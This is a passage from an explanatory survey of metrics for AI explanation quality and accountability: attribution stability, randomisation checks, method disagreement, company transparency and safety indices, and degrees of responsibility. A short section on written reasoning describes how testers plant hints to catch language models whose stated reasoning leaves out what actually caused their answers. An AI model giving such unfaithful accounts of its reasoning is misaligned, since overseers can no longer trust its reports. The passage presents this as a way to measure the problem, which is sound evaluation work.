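where the maximum runs over all inputs *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*. Lower values mean more stability, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal for every use. In one of their examples, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient explanation looked completely different.

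"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" reports that methods such as LIME, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, were less stable than methods based on gradients. It measured instability as the change in the explanation divided by the distance between two inputs, and searched near each input for the neighbour that made this ratio largest. The search used 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The shorter search can make LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are, just as a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust. Sampling noise can make LIME look less stable. If two inputs are 0.001 apart and LIME's attributions vary by 0.02 from run to run, the ratio can reach 20 even if the model treats both inputs identically. Some of LIME's measured instability may therefore be variation between runs.

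Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

*S*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖, for all *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *r*

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Their gradient jumps where two pieces meet, so *L* can grow without limit, whereas *S* stays finite as long as the attributions do.

Both metrics depend on the scale of the attributions, which differs between methods. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore divide each change by the original value, feature by feature. Their relative input stability is

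RIS(*x*) = max ‖(*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)) / *e*(*x*)‖ / max(‖(*x* − *x*′) / *x*‖, ε_min)

where ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero and *x*′ must get the same predicted class as *x*. Relative representation stability, RRS, replaces the change in the input with the relative change in the network's internal numbers, such as the outputs of a hidden layer. Relative output stability, ROS, uses the plain change in the network's raw output scores. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower is better. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when a model reaches the same answer in a different way, and RRS is meant to allow for this.

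### When the faithful explanation is unstable

Suppose a fraud score is the larger of two warning signals, *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂). When the signals move from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the score stays at 1.00, but the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The attributions move by √2 and the inputs by 0.01 × √2, so the ratio of attribution change to input change is 100. The gradient is unstable here because it is faithful to the model, whose score responds to tiny changes in only the first signal before the move and only the second afterwards.

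The table compares five explanations of this pair. Integrated gradients and SHAP use (0, 0) as the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, here with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05.

| Explanation | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 11 |
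| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The useless explanation in the last row has the best score, so the ratio fails the trivial-system check. Yeh and colleagues point out that max-sensitivity has the same flaw, because a constant explanation minimises it.

Both measures also depend on their settings. Starting from (1.00, 0.99), the gradient's max-sensitivity is 0 for any radius below 0.007 and 1.41 for any larger one, because the two signals become equal at about that distance. A thorough search for the local Lipschitz estimate would find a point closer than (0.99, 1.00) where the gradient flips, giving a ratio of nearly 200.

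The relative measures can't be computed for the gradient in this example, because one of its attributions is zero. Adding 0.1 × (*x*₁ + *x*₂) to the fraud score fixes this. The gradient then goes from (1.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1.1), the output still doesn't change, and the RIS for the pair is about 706. The ROS is about 10,000 if ε_min is 0.001 and about a million if it is 0.00001.

RRS is much less strict, as intended, but its value depends on how the network is built. A network with hidden units for *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ has an RRS of 3.6 for this pair. One with hidden units for *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₂ can compute the same score for all positive signals, but its RRS is 5.0.

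### Measuring faithfulness as well

A tester can check an explanation against the model by changing the input and comparing the predicted effect with the real one. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average of

(*I* · *e*(*x*) − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²

over a chosen set of changes *I*. In the fraud example, suppose the tester lowers one signal at a time, starting from (1.00, 0.99). The table gives the square root of the infidelity, which is a typical size of the error.

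| Explanation | One signal falls by 0.005 | One signal falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0022 | 0.25 |
| Always zero | 0.0035 | 0.007 |

The gradient is perfect for small changes, but the zero explanation does better for large ones, because either signal can drop sharply while the other keeps the score high. Lowering both signals together by 0.5 would reveal the zero explanation's error, since the score would then fall by 0.5. Infidelity can therefore detect a constant explanation, but only if the tester picks suitable changes.

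Yeh and colleagues use infidelity to argue that stability and faithfulness need not conflict. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient cut its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where smoothing the gradient (multiplied by the input) lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left max-sensitivity at 1.15. They also asked 16 people to use explanations to work out whether a model relied on a picture or its caption. People shown the explanation with the lowest infidelity were right 88% of the time, compared with about 50% for the other three explanations.

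Moderate smoothing can thus help, but suppliers can also easily raise stability by smoothing more. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the upper limit on SmoothGrad's instability is inversely proportional to σ. In the fraud example, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the ratio from 11 to 1.1 and makes the two signals look almost equally important. Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad 12.7% more stable than other methods on average by their representation and output measures. They used noise of 0.05 both for smoothing and for generating the test inputs, so SmoothGrad's lead may partly reflect that choice.

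### Randomisation tests

A faithful explanation should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and comparing the explanations before and after. In a second test, they retrained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation that stays the same after either change can't depend much on what the model learned.

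The gradient and GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, both passed. The pictures from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They looked convincing because they traced the object in the photograph, much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model.

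For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised explanations fell to about zero almost immediately, but without them the two still looked alike. Yeh and colleagues found a similar gap for the plain gradient after randomising only the last layer of a network, with a correlation of 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the final classification layer made rank correlation fall more steeply than Pearson correlation.

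*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the task can distort the result. If a picture contains one object, the saliency maps for a trained model and a random one may both highlight it. The paper uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass the test on these pictures, so it gives no reason to prefer either. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation and suggests that passing is only a minimum requirement.

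A program that outputs random numbers would also pass the randomisation test, because its explanations change every time, but it would do badly on stability metrics. A program that ignored the input and scrambled the model's weights into a fixed list of scores would do well on both while explaining nothing. Its explanations would be perfectly stable because they would be identical for every payment, and it would pass the randomisation test because they would change completely with new weights.

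### Disagreement between methods

If several methods agree, a bank may feel safer relying on them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. From the interviews, they derived six measures of agreement:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common.
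- Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position.
- Sign agreement instead requires it to push the output in the same direction.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues set *k* to 5 for criminal-justice records with seven features and found that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Chance explains part of the difference. Two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Random orders would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. A tester should report these chance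 levels next to the results.

For a text classifier, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement, though the two pairs also used different methods.

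In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule to resolve disagreements between explanation methods, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because two methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, and makes the amount of disagreement an adjustable setting. This can raise agreement without making any explanation method more accurate.

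### Why some attributions can't answer "what if?"

Methods also disagree because they measure different things. An applicant who has been refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, which means their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. Suppose a loan score depends only on income, the applicant's score is 0.6 and the average score is 0.5. SHAP must then give income an attribution of +0.1, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

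Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that features which don't interact get the same attributions together as they would separately. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling, the proof constructs two models that behave in these ways but have the same attribution. Any test based on the attribution alone therefore satisfies

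specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it isn't. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem requires a rich class of models, such as reasonably large neural networks, and covers the worst model in the class, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads about any particular bank's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of them. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables of data, but no method did well on images, where each pixel counted as a feature.

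They recommend querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and a tester wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. With ten features that may vary together, the tester needs about 20,000 trials for similar certainty. A bank that owns the model can easily run that many, but a customer who can submit only one application can't.

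Stability can even prevent an explanation from giving good advice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions that vary smoothly with the input can fail near a decision boundary. If the right advice switches there from "raise this feature" to "lower it", the explanation has to change abruptly, as the gradient does in the fraud example.

### Retraining and near-duplicate features

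When a bank retrains its loan model every month, the main reason for refusing an applicant may change even if the decision stays the same. Suppose the data contain both an applicant's stated salary and the salary from bank statements, and the two are nearly always equal. One version of the model may rely on the first and the next version on the second, with almost identical decisions. A ranking of inputs by importance that is faithful to each version must put the stated salary first for one and the bank-statement salary first for the other, so it cannot also be stable, which would require the same order for both.

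*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap like this, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer program has checked it. The bank therefore has to give up one of the three properties, and giving up completeness by declaring the two salaries tied is probably the least harmful choice.

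A similar solution is to score related features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but proves a positive result for attributions to groups. In the fraud example, the two signals together have an attribution of 1.00 at both points, so the instability disappears. The bank can no longer tell from this explanation which signal mattered, but the joint reason may be enough for a customer.

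### Testing the metrics themselves

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) tested ten metrics of explanation quality, including max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. They reasoned that a good metric should barely change when small noise leaves the model's predictions the same, but change clearly when a disturbance is large enough to alter them. They disturbed either the inputs or the model's weights and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

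On ImageNet, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and none of the ten metrics was close to perfect. Max-sensitivity scored 0.610 and the local Lipschitz estimate 0.615, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. In another comparison, one faithfulness metric ranked the gradient first of three explanation methods and another ranked it last.

A trivial metric can outscore a real one on this test of metrics. A metric that gives every explanation the same score earns full marks for staying unchanged under noise and none for responding to large disturbances. Its average is 0.5, slightly above the 0.48 of Faithfulness Correlation.

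The parts of the score are more informative. In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity gave a worse result after a large disturbance in only 2.3% of cases. A bank that monitored only max-sensitivity could therefore miss a badly damaged model. A damaged model may really have steadier explanations, so this result isn't necessarily a defect in a stability metric. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their method assesses whether a metric is reliable but not whether it measures the intended quality, because the true explanation of a large network is unknown.

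### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers by writing out their reasoning. Similar wording from run to run shows only that the text is repeatable, because the model may produce the same plausible argument each time while something else determines the answer.

A tester can plant hints to check whether a model's explanations include what caused its answers. Suppose the tester adds a note suggesting a wrong answer to each of 100 questions, and the model switches to the suggested answer on 80 of them. If its reasoning mentions the note in only 20 of those 80 cases, it leaves out a cause of the answer in the other 60, even if the explanations are consistent. A tester can also alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same when the alteration should have changed it, the model probably didn't rely on that step.

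## Scoring accountability: catalogues and company indices

Accountability requires more than an explanation. A customer whose card a fraud detector has blocked may get a stable and faithful explanation and still have nobody to complain to. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the best-known account of accountability as a relation with five parts: an actor, a body to which the actor answers, a duty to explain, a judgement and possible consequences. Maranke Wieringa applied this scheme to algorithms in 2020. In 2023 Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi applied the same idea to AI and named three conditions: the actor recognises the body's authority, the body can question the actor, and the actor's power has limits.

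Transparency, traceability and responsibility are each narrower than accountability. A system is transparent if outsiders can see how it works. It is traceable if its records let somebody reconstruct how it reached a given output. A person is responsible for it if their job is to look after it.

A metric that counts published documents can rank an unaccountable company far above one that is partly accountable. Suppose a bank publishes its fraud detector's code, training data and complete logs, and names the manager in charge. It has no complaints office, and no court or regulator can make it answer questions. The detector is transparent and traceable, and the manager is responsible for it, but nobody is accountable for its mistakes. A second bank publishes nothing but must open its files to a supervisor that can fine it, so it is accountable to the supervisor, though not to its customers.

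### A catalogue of yes-or-no questions

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar definition and divides accountability into responsibility (who answers to whom), auditability (what evidence supports the answer) and redressability (what remedy follows when something goes wrong). The paper collects practices from 40 academic studies and 24 other sources, such as government guidance. One author sorted the material and three others reviewed the result.

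The catalogue has three kinds of metric:

| Kind | What it covers | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Process | What the organisation does | Assigning roles and responsibilities; reporting and responding to incidents |
| Resource | What it can draw on | Auditing guidelines; documentation tools such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model |
| Product | What the work leaves behind | Training certificates; audit reports |

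Most of the scoring is yes or no, but each process metric also comes with a list of considerations for a fuller judgement. Xia and colleagues describe the catalogue as a first step towards finer metrics.

Of the eleven process metrics, five cover how the organisation assigns tasks, sets its risk tolerance and trains its staff, and three cover records of the data, the model and the whole system. A bank could truthfully answer yes to all eight even if nobody could question it.

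Auditing, the ninth, is harder to satisfy. Xia and colleagues ask for internal and external audits, independent auditors and a procedure for acting on the findings. But a yes-or-no answer scores an audit that led to changes the same as one the bank did not act on. To distinguish them, a scorer has to use the longer list of considerations, and two scorers may then disagree.

The last two metrics fall under redress, which the catalogue explains as remedy or compensation for harm. They are incident reporting and response, and built-in redundancy, meaning spare components that take over when one fails. Redundancy is a feature of resilient systems. A backup detector may prevent some harm to customers, but it gives them no claim on the bank if harm occurs anyway. Neither metric measures how many people received a remedy.

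Xia and colleagues also list the problem of "many hands" among the obstacles to accountability. Suppose a bank adapts a language model from one company, runs it on a second company's servers and buys its safety filter from a third. All four may have clear roles on paper, but each can still blame the others after a harmful mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) raises the same uncertainty about whether AI developers or their customers should be held accountable. Giving all four companies a yes for "roles and responsibilities" wouldn't settle who is accountable. Finding the component that failed wouldn't either, because the contracts may assign liability to a company other than the one that supplied it.

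### How few measures concern accountability

*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists 791 measures of whether AI systems respect ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023. It sorts the measures under eleven principles taken from a 2019 review, which placed accountability under responsibility rather than listing it separately.

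A companion analysis, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), found that about 90% of the measures are for fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, with 367 for fairness alone. The other seven principles have 79 measures between them, 17 of which are for sustainability. Responsibility can therefore have at most about 62, or 8% of the total, and probably has far fewer, because those 62 also include the measures for five other principles.

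Most of the measures assess software. About 57% cover the model, 43% its output, 25% how users interact with the output, and 16% the data (a measure can fall into more than one category). The few that assess a full system mostly estimate its energy use or emissions. No category covers regulators, courts or complaints offices, so even a measure of how well customers can challenge a decision would have to go in a category meant for something else.

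Rismani and colleagues searched two databases of computing research, then followed up references and asked three experts for suggestions. Legal scholars and political scientists may have measures of accountability that such a search would miss. The dataset is therefore good evidence that computing researchers rarely measure accountability, but weaker evidence that nobody does.

Rismani and colleagues also matched each measure to the kind of harm it might warn about. They found none for violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking. All 205 measures of harm to society concerned poor information or the environment, leaving cultural, socio-economic and political harm uncovered. These gaps matter for accountability because one person's complaint can hardly put right the harm done when a public body wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits.

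Only 213 of the 791 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set a threshold, which a body needs if it has to pass judgement. The analysis also found no case in which researchers had traced a component's score to harm that users later experienced.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Company indices score developers rather than software. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a scorecard by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and partners at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, each worth one point. One indicator in the first edition was whether a developer disclosed the wages it pays people who prepare its data, so a developer would earn the point for publishing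 the figure even if the wages were low.

The research team scores the companies, but the companies may supply the evidence. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their main model. The team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that one of its authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised all the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

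The mean score was 41 out of 100, and IBM came first. The scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released successors.

A bank that publishes everything and answers to nobody would score very well on an index like this. The index claims to measure transparency, so this is a problem only when a reader treats the score as a measure of accountability.

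### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of the accountability relation. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition of the index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

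Staff at the institute collect the evidence, and seven outside experts grade it. Some experts grade only some of the six domains. In each domain they grade, they give every company a letter from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) and choose how to weigh the indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. It consists mostly of public documents and news reports, plus answers to a 35-question survey from the five companies that returned it. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are truthful.

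The table compares the latest scores with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
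| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because survey engagement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The answers also supply evidence for other domains, including details of unpublished whistleblowing policies. xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, didn't answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The fall has other plausible causes, such as reports that people used its Grok chatbot to produce sexualised images of minors, so it's unclear from the scores how much the missing answers contributed.

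Small differences in these scores mean little. If one of seven experts changed a company's grade by a full letter in one of the six domains, its overall score would move by 1/(7 × 6), or 0.024, which is over twice the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The score would move by more if the domain had fewer graders. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 from one edition to the next, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the institute's table, although the text of the same report still lists a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the experts disagreed.

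Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The experts also looked at what happened to people who spoke up, and found that the record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the policy, which a count of documents would have missed. At Meta, for instance, they criticised the enforcement of an agreement that forbids disparaging the company.

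There was little evidence either way for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some experts saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. A lack of reports may mean that staff are well treated or that they have no safe way to complain, and the two can't be told apart from a grade.

The safety-frameworks domain covers who can stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it's unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. These findings concern how much power the oversight bodies have, which the catalogue and the transparency index hardly address. However, these bodies are part of the companies they are supposed to check.

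A company may answer closely to state officials while telling the public very little. The institute writes that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation, and its report criticises complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". An F for governance does not measure how much officials can demand of such a company.

### What a change in the average means

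The transparency index averaged 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), interprets the drop from 58 to 41 as a loss of transparency. That may be right, but the averages can't establish it because the team also changed the indicators and the list of companies.

Stanford CRFM says the new edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index adds indicators for new developments and makes several others stricter. If a developer satisfied 58 indicators in 2024, and the new edition replaces 15 of those with questions it doesn't answer, its score drops to 43 even though it still discloses everything it did before. Every model's accuracy similarly fell on ImageNet-V2 because the images were harder.

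Four of the 13 companies were new, including DeepSeek and xAI. If the nine returning companies had averaged 58 both times, the four newcomers would have had to average about 3 points to pull the mean down to 41. The newcomers probably explain only part of the fall. The rest is some mixture of stricter questions and less disclosure. Scoring the returning companies' latest reports against the 2024 questions would show how much each contributed.

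The earlier rise is easier to interpret because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, six months later. But the number of developers had grown from 10 to 14, and developers now submitted reports, whereas in 2023 the team had searched for public information itself. Some of the 21 points may have come from information that companies had already been willing to share if asked.

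The safety index's mean score fell from 1.56 for eight companies to 1.27 for nine. Based on published scores, the addition of Mistral accounts for roughly 0.12 of the 0.28-point drop, since the mean without it would have been 1.39. The remaining 0.16 could reflect worse practices, the two new indicators (on serious incidents and military use), a new panel member or stricter grading.

The new indicators can't fully explain the lower grades. Both belong to the current-harms domain, but six of the eight returning companies got a lower grade in risk assessment, which kept the same number of indicators. The institute tells its experts to grade against absolute standards, which should limit drift in grading between editions. To confirm that it did, an outsider would need the same expert's grades for the same company in both editions.

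### Which parts of the relation go unmeasured

The next table sets the four instruments against the five parts of accountability.

| Part | Catalogue by Xia and colleagues | Dataset by Rismani and colleagues | Transparency index | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Assigned roles | No category | The developer | The company, and who owns each risk |
| Body | Internal committee, auditors | No category | Only as disclosed | Internal oversight, channels for whistleblowers |
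| Duty to explain | Records and logs | Explanations of outputs | Main subject | Incident reports, published specifications |
| Judgement | Whether audits take place | No category | Only as disclosed | Whether outsiders test and review |
| Consequences | Incident response | No category | Only as disclosed | Lawsuits and jury findings, as evidence of harm |

All four instruments cover the duty to explain, or at least the material for an explanation. They cover the later items on the list less fully. None scores how often a body outside the company asked a question, got an answer, changed a decision or imposed a penalty.

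The safety index lowers a company's grade for some penalties. One expert counted a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety against Meta. That is reasonable in a domain about harm, but a measure of accountability should count the finding in Meta's favour, because it shows that somebody could hold the company to account. A company beyond the reach of any court would have no such finding on its record.

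A bank could measure part of its accountability from its own complaints. Of 1,000 customers who dispute a blocked card, it could count how many receive a reason, how many get the decision reversed and how many receive compensation. A low reversal rate would be ambiguous, because the original decisions could be accurate or the complaints office could be rejecting valid complaints. A regulator could find out which with a planted-answer check, in which it files 50 complaints about blocks it knows to be wrong. It would score the bank on how many it reverses, regardless of how much the bank documents.

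### The case for scoring disclosure

Index makers can reply that they score disclosure because outsiders can check it, and that a narrow score based on evidence is better than a broad one based on guesses. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It leaves out how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose it. An index of penalties and reversed decisions would need records that many companies and complaints offices don't publish. Disclosure also comes first in practice, because regulators can't judge conduct they don't know about.

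The makers of these indices also hope to change companies' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute says that its index should create "reputational pressure" by making safety practices visible and comparable. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the index, hopes that the ranking will motivate companies and guide policymakers. In this sense, the makers of an index act as a weak version of the body that holds companies to account, since they question companies, judge the answers and impose a bad grade as the consequence.

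The weakness of a company index is that it can't compel companies to answer. Four of the nine companies ignored the safety index's latest survey. When the news agency AFP asked Mistral about ranking last, the company replied that the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so its objection may be valid for some of the indicators, but a company can publish a whistleblowing policy regardless of how it releases its models.

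The record so far suggests that this pressure affects what companies disclose more than how they act. The 21-point rise in the transparency index within six months is what one would expect if companies cared about their scores. But over the four editions of the safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development when their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A company can raise a disclosure score by publishing a file it already has, while keeping a pledge to pause could mean giving up a product launch.

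## Tracing a failure to its cause

Failure attribution means identifying the component, step or party that caused a failure. It differs from feature attribution, which is used to explain single outputs. A regulator can judge a company's conduct only if it knows what that conduct caused. For example, if a bank and its suppliers blame one another for wrongly blocked cards, the regulator doesn't know whom to fine and the bank doesn't know what to repair until somebody finds the cause.

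Someone can cause a failure without deserving blame for it. If a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills him because of a side effect that no doctor yet knows about, few people would blame the doctor.

### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of a cause is to ask whether the failure would have happened without it. This test misses causes when more of them are present than the failure required. If eleven models vote on whether a payment is fraudulent and all eleven are wrong, correcting any one of them still leaves a 10–1 majority for the wrong answer, so by this test no model caused the mistake.

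Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on a definition of causality by Halpern and Pearl that lets the investigator first imagine other changes. They define

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make this factor decisive. A factor that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 error, five other models would have to switch before one model's vote could decide the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 error, every wrong model is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The five models that voted correctly have a degree of 0.

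These degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 error and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 error, so they are not shares of the damage, and a court couldn't use them directly to divide compensation.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If any one of three servers is enough to deliver a payment, and all three are working, each has a degree of 1/3 for the delivery, and the system survives the loss of any two. A low degree therefore indicates the resilience an engineer wants. But the same redundancy divides responsibility among the parts when they all fail together, which is a drawback for a customer who wants to hold somebody responsible.

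Each participant's degree of responsibility can become tiny when many people take part in a decision. In a 1,001–0 majority vote, it is 1/501. The degree also depends on the decision rule. If 20 managers approve a faulty detector and a majority would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/10. If the release needed all 20 signatures, any manager could have stopped it, so each has a degree of 1. A company can therefore dilute responsibility by adding approvers only if no single approver can block the release.

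A more serious objection is that the degree depends on which factors the investigator includes. Suppose the eleven models are copies of one faulty original. An investigator who considers only the votes gives each copy a degree of 1/6. One who also includes the original gives that original a degree of 1, because repairing it alone would have changed the result.

The same facts can produce different degrees of responsibility, depending on how the investigator models them. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the causal model includes only the two throws, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes which stone hit, her degree is 1, but only because the investigator may imagine that Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses. If the investigator rules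 out that scenario, her degree returns to 1/2.

The degree thus fails the set-up check unless the parties first agree on a causal model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal or typical. This matches how people talk about causes. If a garbled amount leads to a blocked card, the bank names the garbled amount as the cause, not the working network connection, although both were necessary for the block. But people can also disagree about what is normal.

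### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern define an actor's degree of blame as the actor's degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the actor considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

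For example, an engineer at a bank might approve an update that breaks the fraud detector. If the engineer believed there was a 2% chance of this, and the update alone would be decisive, the degree of blame is 0.02. If the test report on the engineer's desk implied a 60% chance, a lawyer could argue for 0.6 on the grounds that the engineer should have read it. The formula doesn't determine which probability to use. It also leaves out the actor's intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern acknowledge are necessary for moral judgement.

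### Accountability in security protocols

Computer security has a stricter notion of accountability for protocols, which are sets of rules for exchanging messages, for instance to hold an auction online. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a general definition in *Accountability* because no existing definition let them assess how much accountability a protocol provides. The idea is that when something goes wrong, a judge must be able to name a party that caused it and must never name a party that followed the rules.

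A tester should report both the share of violations for which the judge names a guilty party and the share of accusations that fall on innocent ones. Both are needed because a judge can always include the culprit by accusing everybody, and can avoid accusing the innocent by accusing nobody.

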